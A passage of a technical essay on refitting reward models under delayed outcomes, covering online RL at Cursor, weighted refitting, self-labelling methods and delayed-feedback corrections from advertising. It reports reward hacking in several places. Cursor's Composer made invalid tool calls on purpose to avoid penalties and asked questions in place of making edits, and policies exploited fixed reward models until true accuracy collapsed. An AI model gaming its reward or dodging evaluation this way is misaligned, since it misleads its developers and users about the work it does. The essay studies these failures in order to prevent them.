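If ε is 0.01, a value invented for the example, the push toward Y becomes 0.21 and the push away from Y′ becomes 0.19. With this change, training no longer collapsed and didn't have to be slower.

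It is less clear why such a small term matters, and the researchers developed their methods by trial and error. One plausible reason is that without the nudge, the two pushes are equal and opposite, so the first term depends only on the difference between ln π(Y) and ln π(Y′). That difference can grow even while both answers become less probable. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be much worse. The nudge adds a slight push towards answers that the policy has written and the reward model has scored.

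Whatever its cause, the collapse weakens the simplest argument for frequent refitting, because it happened even though the reward model was receiving new labels on the current policy's answers after every batch. New labels can correct an outdated predictor, but they can't fix an unstable method of updating the policy.

The information-directed version adds 100 small networks that share most of the reward model, so each pair of answers gets 100 estimates of p. The system sends the simulator the pair whose estimates vary most. For example, if the policy is asked whether a passage expressed positive or negative sentiment, it might write "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The simulator's choice between those teaches the reward model almost nothing. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral." is more useful.

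With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The headline tenfold reduction reflects both frequent refitting on the current policy's answers and a better choice of which answers to label. The periodic version and the ordinary online version also did much better than the offline one, but the tenfold figure doesn't apply to them.

Asghari and colleagues also state that periodic refitting helps more as the period gets shorter, but their experiments give only limited support for this. They report only one period, 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Until the first refit, the periodic version collects labels on the starting policy's answers, just like the offline version. The periodic version also retrains both models from their starting points at every refit, while the online version keeps adjusting the same two, so the comparison changes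 both the method and the frequency of refitting. Retraining from the start also takes a great deal of compute when the period is short.

The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates w at different numbers of choices n, with a and b as adjustable constants, and extended the curves. On this projection, a million choices with the information-directed version would match a billion with offline training. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve about 5,000-fold. Such a long extension is very sensitive to b. To halve the remaining distance to a perfect win rate, training would need 1,024 times as many choices if b were 0.10, but only about 320 times as many if b were 0.12. The tenfold saving is a much firmer result.

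The same simulator supplied the labels and scored the final answers, so the win rate would rise even if the policy had learned to produce answers that the simulator scores highly but people would dislike. Using a larger model as the simulator makes its choices more complex but doesn't remove this problem.

For slow outcomes, the experiment's biggest limitation is that its simulator returns results immediately. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. If customers took 90 days to decide in each round, this would take 77 years. A sales team could send thousands of proposals at once or keep updating the agent while it waits, but most labels would then come from an older version of the agent, and the team would lose the main advantage of the experiment's method.

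Selecting uncertain pairs may transfer better. A label on a proposal for which 100 estimates differ widely is likely to be informative even if it arrives three months later, though less so if the agent has stopped writing such proposals by then. The team would have to send some customers proposals whose chances of success it doesn't know, and each customer would receive only one, so the team couldn't compare two proposals directly. Asghari and colleagues list agents whose actions have delayed consequences as future work.

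### Cursor's production loops

Cursor frequently updates models using real users' responses to the models' current behaviour. The first was Tab, its code-suggestion model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, considered training a separate model to predict whether a user would accept a suggestion. GitHub's Copilot had used a similar small model, which took 11 features of the situation as input, and hid suggestions scoring below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself on users' decisions, so there was no separate predictor to refit.

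In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25 percent chance of accepting it. The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

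Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company gathers billions of tokens (word pieces) from users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for serious declines, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes five hours, and users usually react to a suggested edit within one, so the data are entirely or almost entirely on-policy. Cursor says that training on data from older versions would make overoptimization more likely.

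In A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often after this training. Users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, but the tests measured people doing their own work, so the results are more convincing on this point than a simulator's preferences.

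Fast feedback did not stop Composer from exploiting its reward. The model uses tools to read files and run commands, and at first Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A sales team could create the same problem by leaving out proposals with missing records, if the agent can influence which records go missing.

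The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking more and more, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

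Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, and that each trick works like a bug report. This is partly right, because a user who wanted an edit and received a question will notice, whereas a model that exploits a simulated task gets a higher score. But the reward did not correct either problem by itself, and people at Cursor had to change the rules. The falling number of edits was also visible without outcome labels, as longer proposals would be.

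Cursor's loop turns users' actions into a reward, and the company does not report fitting a predictor of delayed success. Its results therefore support frequent updates when user reactions arrive quickly, but they don't show how well a refitted predictor can stand in for an outcome that is months away.

Cursor expects its feedback to become slower and less frequent as agents take on longer tasks in the background, because they may return to the user only every few hours or less often. The company thinks this feedback will also be clearer, since the user will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit, and it is adapting its loop accordingly. If an agent works for eight hours and Cursor still releases a version every five hours, at least one newer version will be out before the user reacts.

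Distributing new versions is unlikely to be the obstacle to refitting often. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor sends only the changes in the model's weights after each training step, a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion parameters. Its main training run for Composer 2 used simulated coding environments, where an agent can attempt many tasks without waiting for a user. One goal the report lists for future versions is longer-term training signals for tasks that would take a person hours.

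The next version, Composer 2.5, came out in May 2026. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) describes a way to give feedback on a single step in a long rollout. For example, when the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the system inserts a short hint at that point listing the available tools. It then trains the model to respond without the hint as it would have with it. Cursor also used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2, and reported that these led the model to exploit the reward more. Feedback on individual steps helps when someone can already see what went wrong, but nobody can write such a hint for a sales proposal whose weakness will only become clear when the customer rejects it.

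In a later talk, recorded in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson described two connected loops. In the outer loop, the company learns from users' comments and A/B tests which behaviour to improve. It then builds tests, training tasks and rewards for an inner loop, where the model trains without waiting for users. Cursor also derives smaller reward and judge models from its best model to help train the next one.

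## Limiting how far the policy moves and reusing old labels

While the sales team waits for outcome labels on its current agent's work, it can limit how far training moves the agent and reuse the labels it already has. The main argument for these measures is that the team can use both today. If the agent stays close to the work that the labels describe, the predictor should stay fairly accurate. If the team adapts the predictor to what the agent writes now, the agent may be able to move further before the predictor misleads it. The question is how much the team can gain without learning how customers respond to new kinds of proposal.

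### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual way to restrain a policy is to subtract a penalty from its reward:

reward = p(h) − λ · KL(current policy ‖ reference policy).

The reference is normally the policy at the start of training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues say the penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate.

For a choice between a few options, the best policy under this reward multiplies each option's reference probability by exp(p/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy writes four-page and eight-page proposals equally often, and the predictor returns 0.30 and 0.50 for them, as the straight line fitted on short proposals did. The table shows the best policy for different penalties and the share of customers who would sign.

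| | Reference policy | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eight-page proposals | 50% | 55% | 88% | 100% |
| Signing rate if the predictor is right | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Signing rate if eight pages really earn 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The strong penalty removes nine tenths of the loss when the predictor is wrong and nine tenths of the gain when it is right. It can't reduce the loss without also reducing the gain, because it depends only on how far the policy has moved.

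Early stopping means ending training before the true result declines, or going back to a version from before the decline. If the true result depended only on the divergence, as in the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, a penalty and early stopping would give the same result at the same divergence. Their experiments roughly matched this, since a penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence and so worked much like early stopping.

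The shape of their curve favours stopping early when nobody knows where the peak is. With the invented values used earlier, the peak was at 41, 106 or 403 nats, depending on β. A team that stops at 40 nats gets nearly all of the peak gain if the peak is at 41 nats, 91 percent if it is at 106 and 68 percent if it is at 403. A team that trains to 403 nats gets the whole gain if the peak is there, but if the peak is at 41, the agent ends up worse than it was before training. That last result relies on the logarithmic formula far past the peak, where it is least certain, but any curve that falls steeply enough after its peak also favours stopping early.

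Penalties can also be too strong. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the penalty strength in ordinary training, a strength of 0.03 gave a better gold score than the default of 0.05. Without a gold model, a sales team would have to choose the strength or the stopping point from indirect signs.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and outputs that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. The sales team could track all of these on the day the agent writes a proposal. This tracking may still miss a decline, as the extra predictors did in Choudhury's household game. The survey also recommends testing the trained policy with a measure other than the reward model that trained it, but the sales team has no quick measure of that kind for the signing rate.

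Developers still have to choose a version of the model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open language model whose developers released the version from iteration 29 of a run against a fixed reward model. They subtracted a penalty for long answers and monitored the reward on a separate set of prompts, Arena-Hard v2. New prompts can show whether a gain extends beyond the training prompts, but if the same reward model scores the answers, the kinds of answers it overrates will score too high on both sets.

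### Reweighting old labels

Instead of holding the agent back, the team can give each old label a weight that reflects how likely the current agent is to produce the same work. For any loss,

average loss on new work = average of (w × loss) on old work,

where w is the current policy's probability of producing the work divided by the old policy's. This is called importance weighting. With enough labels, it removes the inconsistency that arises when a predictor fitted on one policy's work has to score another's.

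Ackermann and colleagues apply it to pairs of answers in six steps:

1. Fit a reward model on labelled pairs from the first policy, with equal weights.
2. Train the policy on the reward model's scores for a set number of samples, with a KL penalty toward the reference policy, which at first is the starting one.
3. For each old pair, multiply the current policy's probabilities of the two answers, and divide by the same product for the first policy.
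4. Refit the reward model on the same pairs and labels, with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight.
5. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the refitted model should now be more accurate near it.
6. Return to step 2.

The third step requires no new answers or labels. The probability of the prompt and the probability that a person prefers one answer are the same above and below the line, so they cancel. In the sale, the customer's file and the customer's decision cancel in the same way, leaving

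w(h) = product over the agent's actions of π_now(action) / π_old(action),

with each probability depending on everything earlier in the record. The customer's decision cancels only if customers still respond to a given proposal as they did before.

The team also needs the old policy's probability for every labelled rollout, so it would have to record these probabilities when the agent writes each proposal, or keep every policy version that produced labelled rollouts. It couldn't weight proposals written by human salespeople this way, since nobody knows the probability that a salesperson would write a given proposal.

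### How the weights become extreme

Suppose the team has labels on 1,000 proposals, of which 10 had eight pages, and the agent now writes eight pages 80 percent of the time. Each old eight-page proposal gets a weight of 0.80/0.01 = 80, and each of the other 990 gets 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2. The 10 eight-page proposals carry 80 percent of the total weight. One more signature among those 10 customers would have raised the estimated signing rate for eight pages by 10 percentage points.

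A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which is about 16 here. The team has 1,000 labels, but for scoring the current agent's work, they are worth about as much as 16 fresh ones.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures the shift from the labelled data with the chi-square divergence, which equals the average squared weight minus 1. In the example the divergence is about 63, and dividing 1,000 by 1 plus the divergence gives the same effective sample size. The paper splits the shift into a part due to new prompts and a part due to the new policy. A KL penalty limits only the part due to the policy, so if the company starts selling to hospitals instead of restaurants, the labels become less relevant even if the agent has not changed.

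Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and, for typical models, shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight is 80, a team would need about 6,400 times as many labels to get the same guarantee as with equal weights. This is a worst case, but it shows why reweighting works best when the policy has moved only a little.

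Whole texts give much more extreme weights than page counts do. Suppose the current agent makes each of a proposal's 500 word pieces 2 percent more probable than the old agent did. The proposal's weight is then 1.02 to the power of 500, or about 20,000. If each word piece in a second proposal of the same length became 2 percent less probable, that proposal's weight would be about 0.00004. A refit on both would in effect use only the first.

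Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising each to a small power η, set to 0.001 in their language-model experiments. The weight of 20,000 becomes 1.01, and the weight of 0.00004 becomes 0.99. They also cap the weight at 10 before flattening by dividing by a mixture of the old and new probabilities instead of the old probability alone, but this made no noticeable difference. They describe the flattened weight as roughly the geometric mean of the ratios for individual word pieces. For their chatbot answers of 106 pieces, an exact geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.009 for one answer or 0.005 for a pair, so their exponent of 0.001 flattens the weights more than a geometric mean would.

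Flattening reduces the variance but reintroduces some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove. With weights between 0.99 and 1.01, a refit is nearly the same as an unweighted fit to the old data. The proof of consistency applies to the full weights, so it doesn't explain why the flattened version works.

### Results of weighted refitting

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method mainly on summarizing Reddit posts. The starting policy generated about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and a gold model with 8 billion parameters chose the better summary in each. They measured quality by win rate, which is how often the gold model chose a policy's summary over the dataset's reference summary. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a win rate of 62.9 percent, averaged over three random seeds. Their method reached 71.4 percent after one weighted refit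 and 73.6 percent after two.

Single runs with three other policies also improved, from 80.5 to 89.6 percent, from 47.3 to 75.4 percent, and from 64.9 to 79.8 percent. The gains were much smaller on a chatbot task, about 3 points in win rate for each of two models. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as the source of labels and the final judge, the method raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0 to 70.4 percent. In every test, the same source supplied the labels and judged the result, so these experiments show that the method makes better use of a given set of preferences, which a team with slow labels needs.

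A separate comparison, with one seed, shows how much each change contributed:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| With a reset of the optimizer and value function | 60.0% |
| With a moving KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one weighted refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two weighted refits | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference therefore gave about two thirds of the total gain without refitting the reward model. This complicates the case for limiting how far the policy moves, because the gold score still rose when training went further than the original penalty allowed, even though the reward model had seen only the first policy's answers. Weakening the penalty instead also helped, but less than the full method at every strength tested.

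The remaining 4.2 points may not come from the weights. Ackermann and colleagues did not test a version that moved the reference and refitted the reward model with equal weights, so a second fit might have helped even without the weighting. The results for different amounts of flattening also give little reason to credit the weights. After one refit, the win rate was 74.3 percent at η = 0.001, 70.0 percent at 0.003, 74.3 percent at 0.01 and 72.2 percent at 0.03. All four settings beat ordinary training, which reached 64.4 percent in that comparison, but stronger weighting (higher η) did not steadily improve the win rate.

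*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers a different explanation for the benefit of moving the reference. It argues that regular resets lead to flatter maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters alter the reward less. On this view, training needs enough steps between resets because the slope falls substantially only after the reward has stopped rising. Its experiments also used Reddit summaries and a gold model, so the supporting evidence comes from much the same task.

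Ackermann and colleagues also tested how long to train between refits. An interval of 100,000 samples gave a better final gold score than 50,000 or 25,000, and a better score at the same divergence. An interval of 10,000 was significantly worse. They suggest the cause is the value function, a second model that estimates the reward the policy can expect for a prompt. Their training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses it to judge whether an answer did better or worse than expected. They reset the value function at every refit, and it stayed inaccurate for about the first 20,000 samples, so with an interval of 10,000 the policy would never train with an accurate one.

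If that explanation is right, the disadvantage of short intervals should shrink under GRPO, which has no value function to reset. They used GRPO for their largest policy but did not vary the interval there. They also note that shorter intervals did better early in training, so a team that can run only a few updates might prefer them. Each refit in this test reused the original labels, and each interval had only one run, so the result does not show how often to refit when new outcomes are arriving.

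Refitting took less time than policy training. Computing the weights took 10 minutes and fitting the model took 42, while each round of policy training took 169 minutes. Two refits lengthened the whole process from 549 to 653 minutes. The gains slowed in later rounds, with a single run reaching 74.4 percent after three refits and 74.9 percent after four.

### Refitting without new outcome labels

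Weighted refitting does not use the content of the new proposals. Other methods train the predictor on current outputs, but they need a substitute for the missing outcomes. DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), combines old labels with unlabelled new texts. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) check some of the policy's answers against an answer key. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that the policy's newer answers are better than its older ones. SAVE (Wang and colleagues, May 2026) uses the reward model's own scores as labels.

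| Method | Outputs used in the refit | Source of the labels | Outside truth about current outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted refitting | Old ones, reweighted | People or a gold model, before training | None |
| DIAL | Old labelled and new unlabelled ones | People, for the old ones only | None |
| Cooper | Current answers and altered copies | A rule that checks the final answer | An answer key |
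| Mutual-Taught | Newer and older policies' answers | The assumption that newer is better | None |
| SAVE | Current answers | The reward model's own scores | None |

DIAL adds a second output to the reward model, called a critic, which estimates how far apart the model's internal representations of the old and new texts are. Training reduces that distance while the reward model keeps learning from the old labels. If the old proposals have up to four pages and the new ones have eight, this training pushes the reward model to ignore length, because length reveals which group a proposal belongs to. The reward model might then stop treating longer proposals as always better. But it could not learn that customers dislike eight pages, because the old labels only cover proposals of up to four pages.

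One of Wu and Choudhury's tests resembles the longer proposals. They fitted a reward model on ratings of short argument fragments and tested it on long student essays. Its correlation with the true ratings was 0.52 without DIAL and 0.58 with it, while a model fitted on labelled essays reached 0.86, so DIAL recovered less than a fifth of the difference. DIAL did much better when the unlabelled texts came from the same source as the labelled ones. With 10 labelled examples from a safety dataset, accuracy averaged 92 percent with DIAL and 84.5 percent without it. In both tests the new texts were fixed in advance, whereas a policy in training keeps moving toward whatever the predictor overrates.

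Cooper refits its reward model at every training step on mathematics problems. A program compares the policy's final answers with the key, and Cooper picks a solution whose answer the program marks correct. Another language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the new answer is wrong. The reward model then learns to score the correct solution higher than the rewritten one. When Hong and colleagues tested the program, 96 percent of the answers it accepted were right, but it accepted only 63 percent of the right answers. Cooper therefore uses the program to choose reliable examples and leaves the scoring of all other answers to the reward model.

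The refits prevented a collapse. With a fixed reward model, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved until about step 120, when its accuracy on 500 test problems began to fall sharply as its training reward rose to nearly 1. It finished at 29.7 percent, down from 54.6 percent before training. With Cooper it finished at 58.1 percent. The reward model was about 89 percent accurate on a standard test before training and stayed near 90 percent throughout the refits, so accuracy on a fixed test did little to show whether the policy could exploit the reward model. Using the checking program alone as the reward gave 57.6 percent, almost as good as Cooper. The sales team has no such program, because no rule can determine on the day of writing whether a customer will sign.

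Mutual-Taught trains the policy and reward model without an answer key. The policy first trains on the current reward model's choices. The reward model then learns to prefer the new policy's answer to the old policy's for each prompt. Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the current reward model strongly prefers the older answer. They also use the reward model to pick the best version of the policy, and stop when that version wins less than 60 percent of comparisons with the previous one. After two policy updates with a reward-model refit between them, the policy's win rate on a chatbot test, adjusted for answer length, rose from 23.1 to 54.1 percent. Three rounds with a fixed reward model reached 47.2 percent. GPT-4 judged both, which is some independent evidence that the newer answers were better.

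For the sales agent, the method's central assumption could reinforce the predictor's errors. Suppose the predictor overrates eight-page proposals and training makes the agent write more of them. The refit would label the new eight-page proposals as better than the old four-page ones, and the filter would keep those pairs because the same predictor scores the longer proposals higher, so each refit would strengthen the error. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimization may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

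SAVE carries a similar risk. Its reward model estimates the average score that the current policy will earn on each prompt. SAVE labels answers above that average as good and those below as bad, ignores close cases, and trains the reward model to separate good from bad more clearly. The model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0 to 77.3 percent, compared with 76.4 percent after further training on fixed preference data. Replacing the learned estimate with the mean score of each group of answers lowered accuracy to about 69 percent. A policy trained afresh with the improved reward model won 54.2 percent of length-adjusted comparisons, compared with 51.7 percent with the original.

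These gains show that a reward model can learn from current outputs without new labels, perhaps by becoming more consistent on texts it already scores roughly correctly. But if the predictor scores eight-page proposals at 0.50 and customers sign only 20 percent of them, SAVE will treat those proposals as good examples too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it produces text. That may help the reward model follow changes in the policy, but it again adds no new information about outcomes. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it raised the same win rate only from 51.7 to 52.0 percent.

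### A fixed judge that stayed calibrated

A strong enough predictor may not need refitting during a short run. In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, reported training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with a fixed judge of about 27 billion parameters. The judge reads a solution, without the correct answer, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. They average its estimates over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust the result q with

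reward = σ(1.036 · ln(q/(1 − q)) − 0.556), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

For example, an estimate of 0.80 becomes 0.71. The two constants were fitted on 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models and kept fixed throughout training.

They used an answer key to check all 25,600 solutions that the policy wrote over 100 training steps. They grouped the judge's estimates into ten ranges and compared the average estimate in each with the share of solutions that were correct. The average difference, called the expected calibration error, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary readout of the judge's underlying language model adjusted in the same way. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign of the growing gap that overoptimization produces.

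The policy's accuracy also rose, from 72.2 to 76.8 percent on the same kind of 500-problem test that Hong and colleagues used. It reached 76.9 percent when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8 percent with random rewards. The policy's average solution grew from 837 to 1,056 word pieces, so the judge remained accurate while the policy's behaviour changed noticeably. Training on the answer key lengthened solutions by almost the same amount, which suggests that the longer solutions were a real improvement.

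The result comes from one run of one small policy with a much larger judge, and 100 steps may be too few to reveal exploitation. Hong and colleagues' fixed reward model was also doing well at step 100, and their steps used larger batches. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17 percent of the solutions were right. A sales predictor could become overconfident in the same way if the company moved into a market where few customers sign.

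A fixed judge also has an easier job on tasks with answer keys than on delayed outcomes. A capable judge can work out whether a mathematical answer is right from the problem and the answer alone, but whether a customer signs depends partly on budgets and competing offers that don't appear in the record. The correct mathematical answer also never changes, while customers' tastes and rivals' prices do. Success at judging mathematics therefore shows that a fixed predictor can withstand some policy drift, but it is little evidence of how the predictor would fare in a changing market.

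The judge's results on computer code are a better guide to the sale. In a test on existing programs, only 74 percent of those it scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 87 percent of mathematical solutions with such scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the lower figure to the judge reading the code without running it, so it can miss a case that makes the program fail a hidden test. Readjusting its estimates with 100 labelled programs reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. A sales team could also readjust its predictor with 100 labels, but complete labels for the current agent's proposals would still take 90 days to arrive.

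## Correcting labels that are still incomplete

The sales team can include the last 90 days of proposals when it refits its predictor. Online advertisers have a similar problem, because a purchase may come days or weeks after a click on an advertisement. Since 2014, researchers have developed ways to train on recent clicks before their outcomes are final. The argument is that recent cases reflect the current market and policy, and that a statistical model can estimate and remove the errors in their labels. These methods have worked well in advertising, but whether they would work in policy training depends largely on whether a new policy changes how long customers take to decide.

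### Choosing a waiting window

The simplest way to use recent cases is to set a waiting window, the time to wait after a rollout before treating a missing success as a failure. If the window is 14 days and a customer signs on day 40, the proposal enters the training data as a false failure. A longer window leaves fewer false failures but makes the training data older.

Most tests use records published by Criteo, an advertising company. They cover about 16 million clicks over 60 days, of which 23 percent led to a purchase or similar action, called a conversion, within 30 days. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) found that 30 percent of these conversions came within an hour of the click, half came more than a day later, and 13 percent came more than two weeks later. They conclude that labelling about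 90 percent of cases correctly requires waiting at least two weeks.

That figure describes only the clicks that lead to a conversion. Most clicks never convert, so a one-day window gives almost 90 percent of all clicks the right label. But the measured conversion rate is then about 11 percent instead of 23. When successes are uncommon, the overall share of correct labels is a poor measure of whether a window is long enough.

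*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measures how much information the labels carry about the final outcome. On the Criteo data, this amount rises from 0.24 nats with a 12-hour window to 0.52 with a 30-day window, out of a possible 0.53. The paper also compares predictors by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random success above a random failure. With short windows, a predictor fitted with every open case counted as a failure has an AUC about 2 percentage points lower than one fitted on final labels. With a 30-day window, there is no difference.

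A longer window makes the data older in a live system, though it did not in that test, where the records were fixed. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) report in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating the model could badly hurt its performance. The sales team's market changes more slowly, but its agent may change quickly. With a new version every five hours, even a 14-day window puts the newest labels 67 versions behind the current agent.

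### Chapelle's delay model

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) added a second model that predicts the delay, so that open cases don't all count as failures. Let p be the probability that a customer eventually signs. Suppose the delay for those who sign follows an exponential distribution with rate r, so the mean delay is 1/r. Both p and r can depend on the customer and the proposal.

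If a customer signs after d days, the likelihood is p · r · exp(−rd). A proposal can still be open after e days for two reasons. Either the customer will never sign, which has probability 1 − p, or the customer will sign later, which has probability p · exp(−re). The likelihood of an open case is therefore

1 − p + p · exp(−re).

Developers fit p and r to make the observed signatures and open cases as likely as possible. They then keep the model of p as the success predictor and discard the delay model.

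Suppose that 10 percent of customers eventually sign, with a mean delay of 30 days. After 14 days, exp(−14/30) = 0.627, so 62.7 percent of the eventual signatures are still to come. Only 3.7 percent of the proposals look successful. The chance that an open one will still succeed is

0.0627 / (0.90 + 0.0627) = 6.5 percent.

This chance falls to 3.9 percent after 30 days and 0.6 percent after 90. The model has no deadline, so it also counts the 5 percent of signatures that would come after day 90. A team that counted every case still open on day 14 as a failure would estimate the success rate at 3.7 percent, just over a third of the true value.

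The likelihood also determines how much each open case lowers the estimate of p. With these numbers, a proposal that has been open for 14 days lowers it about a third as much as a certain failure would, and a proposal sent yesterday lowers it about 3 percent as much. The team therefore doesn't need to set a date after which an open case counts as a failure.

The weak point of these corrections is the shape they assume for the delays. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, often fit no standard distribution, have long tails and can change over time. Yasui and colleagues found a 24-hour cycle in the Criteo delays, because people tend to browse at the same time each day. Business contracts might similarly bunch at the end of a quarter.

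### Weighting false failures

Ktena and colleagues use neither the waiting window nor the delay model. Every advertisement enters training immediately as a failure. If the user later clicks on it, it enters again as a success. If 10 of 100 proposals are eventually signed, this method produces 100 failure records and 10 success records, so the apparent success rate is 10/110, or 9.1 percent.

To correct this, they multiply each success's loss by 1 + p and each failure's by (1 − p)(1 + p). With p at 0.10, the successes have a total weight of 11 and the failures 99, which restores the rate of 10 percent. Since p isn't known in advance, they use the predictor's current estimate and prove that the updates still point toward the true value. A simpler alternative is to fit the apparent rate b and convert it with p = b/(1 − b).

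The models were trained on 668 million video advertisements and then tested live for a week. Revenue per thousand requests was 55 percent higher with the weights than with ordinary training on the same records, and 54 percent higher with the conversion formula. The test ignored advertisers' budgets and compared the methods with a model that made no correction, so these figures mainly show the revenue lost by ignoring false failures. A third method did well on stored data but became unstable after two days of live training.

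This correction suits Twitter's short delays better than the sale's longer delays, because it removes the distortion from entering successful cases twice but can't account for successes that haven't arrived yet. Fourteen days after the team sends 100 proposals, it has 100 failure records and on average 3.7 success records, so the formula gives 3.7 percent.

Yasui and colleagues correct for successes still to come. They divide the weight of each observed success by the probability that an eventual success would have been observed by now, and reduce the weight of each open case by the chance that it will still succeed. In the 14-day example, a signature gets a weight of 1/0.373 = 2.68 and an open case gets 0.935. The 3.7 percent of cases with a signature then count as 10 percent, and the open cases count as 90 percent.

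To estimate these probabilities without assuming an exponential delay, they take the records as they stood at an earlier date, such as a week ago, and check which of the cases open then have since succeeded. A model learns from these cases how likely an open case is to succeed, given its age and features. On the Criteo data, this reduced the cross-entropy loss to 0.393, compared with 0.399 for Chapelle's model and 0.408 with no correction. In a 14-day live test on one campaign, conversions rose by 31 percent and spending by 28 percent. The cost per conversion hardly changed, so the correction mainly stopped the system from bidding too little.

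### Changing the labels

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* that weighting can increase the influence of successes that have arrived, but has nothing to increase if no customer has yet signed a certain kind of proposal. They instead replace the label of each open case with its estimated chance of still succeeding. An open proposal would get a label of 0.065 on day 14 instead of 0. They prove that the average loss then equals the loss on the final labels if the estimated chances are right.

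They estimate the chances in the same way, by pretending they collected the data earlier. On the Criteo data, going back about a week worked best. A shorter gap mislabelled more of the late successes, and a longer one left only older cases to learn from. Averaged over four kinds of neural network, the method closed 78 percent of the AUC gap between ignoring the delay and knowing all the final labels. The correction was least accurate for the slowest successes, which it told apart from true failures with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.87 for the quickest of the late successes.

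For the sales agent, the accuracy of the new labels depends on how closely new proposals resemble old ones. Suppose the agent starts writing eight-page proposals and none of the first 20 has won a signature after 14 days. Weighting would estimate their success rate at zero, while label correction would estimate it at 6.5 percent. The 6.5 percent, however, is based on how customers responded to shorter proposals.

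*Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) adds confirmed failures to the training data. Each case enters training after 15 minutes with a provisional label. It enters again with a positive label if a conversion arrives late, or with a negative label if none arrives. Earlier methods repeated only the late successes, which made cases like them too common in the data. On the Criteo data, the new method recovered 90 percent of the AUC gap between a model that was no longer updated and one trained with every outcome known, compared with 77 percent for Ktena and colleagues' weights. It did best when it counted a case as a confirmed failure after three days without a conversion, although conversions could take 30.

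It is also possible to avoid guessing the labels. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, divide the delay into periods and predict the chance of success in each, given no earlier success. If these chances are h₁, h₂ and so on, the overall success rate is

p = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

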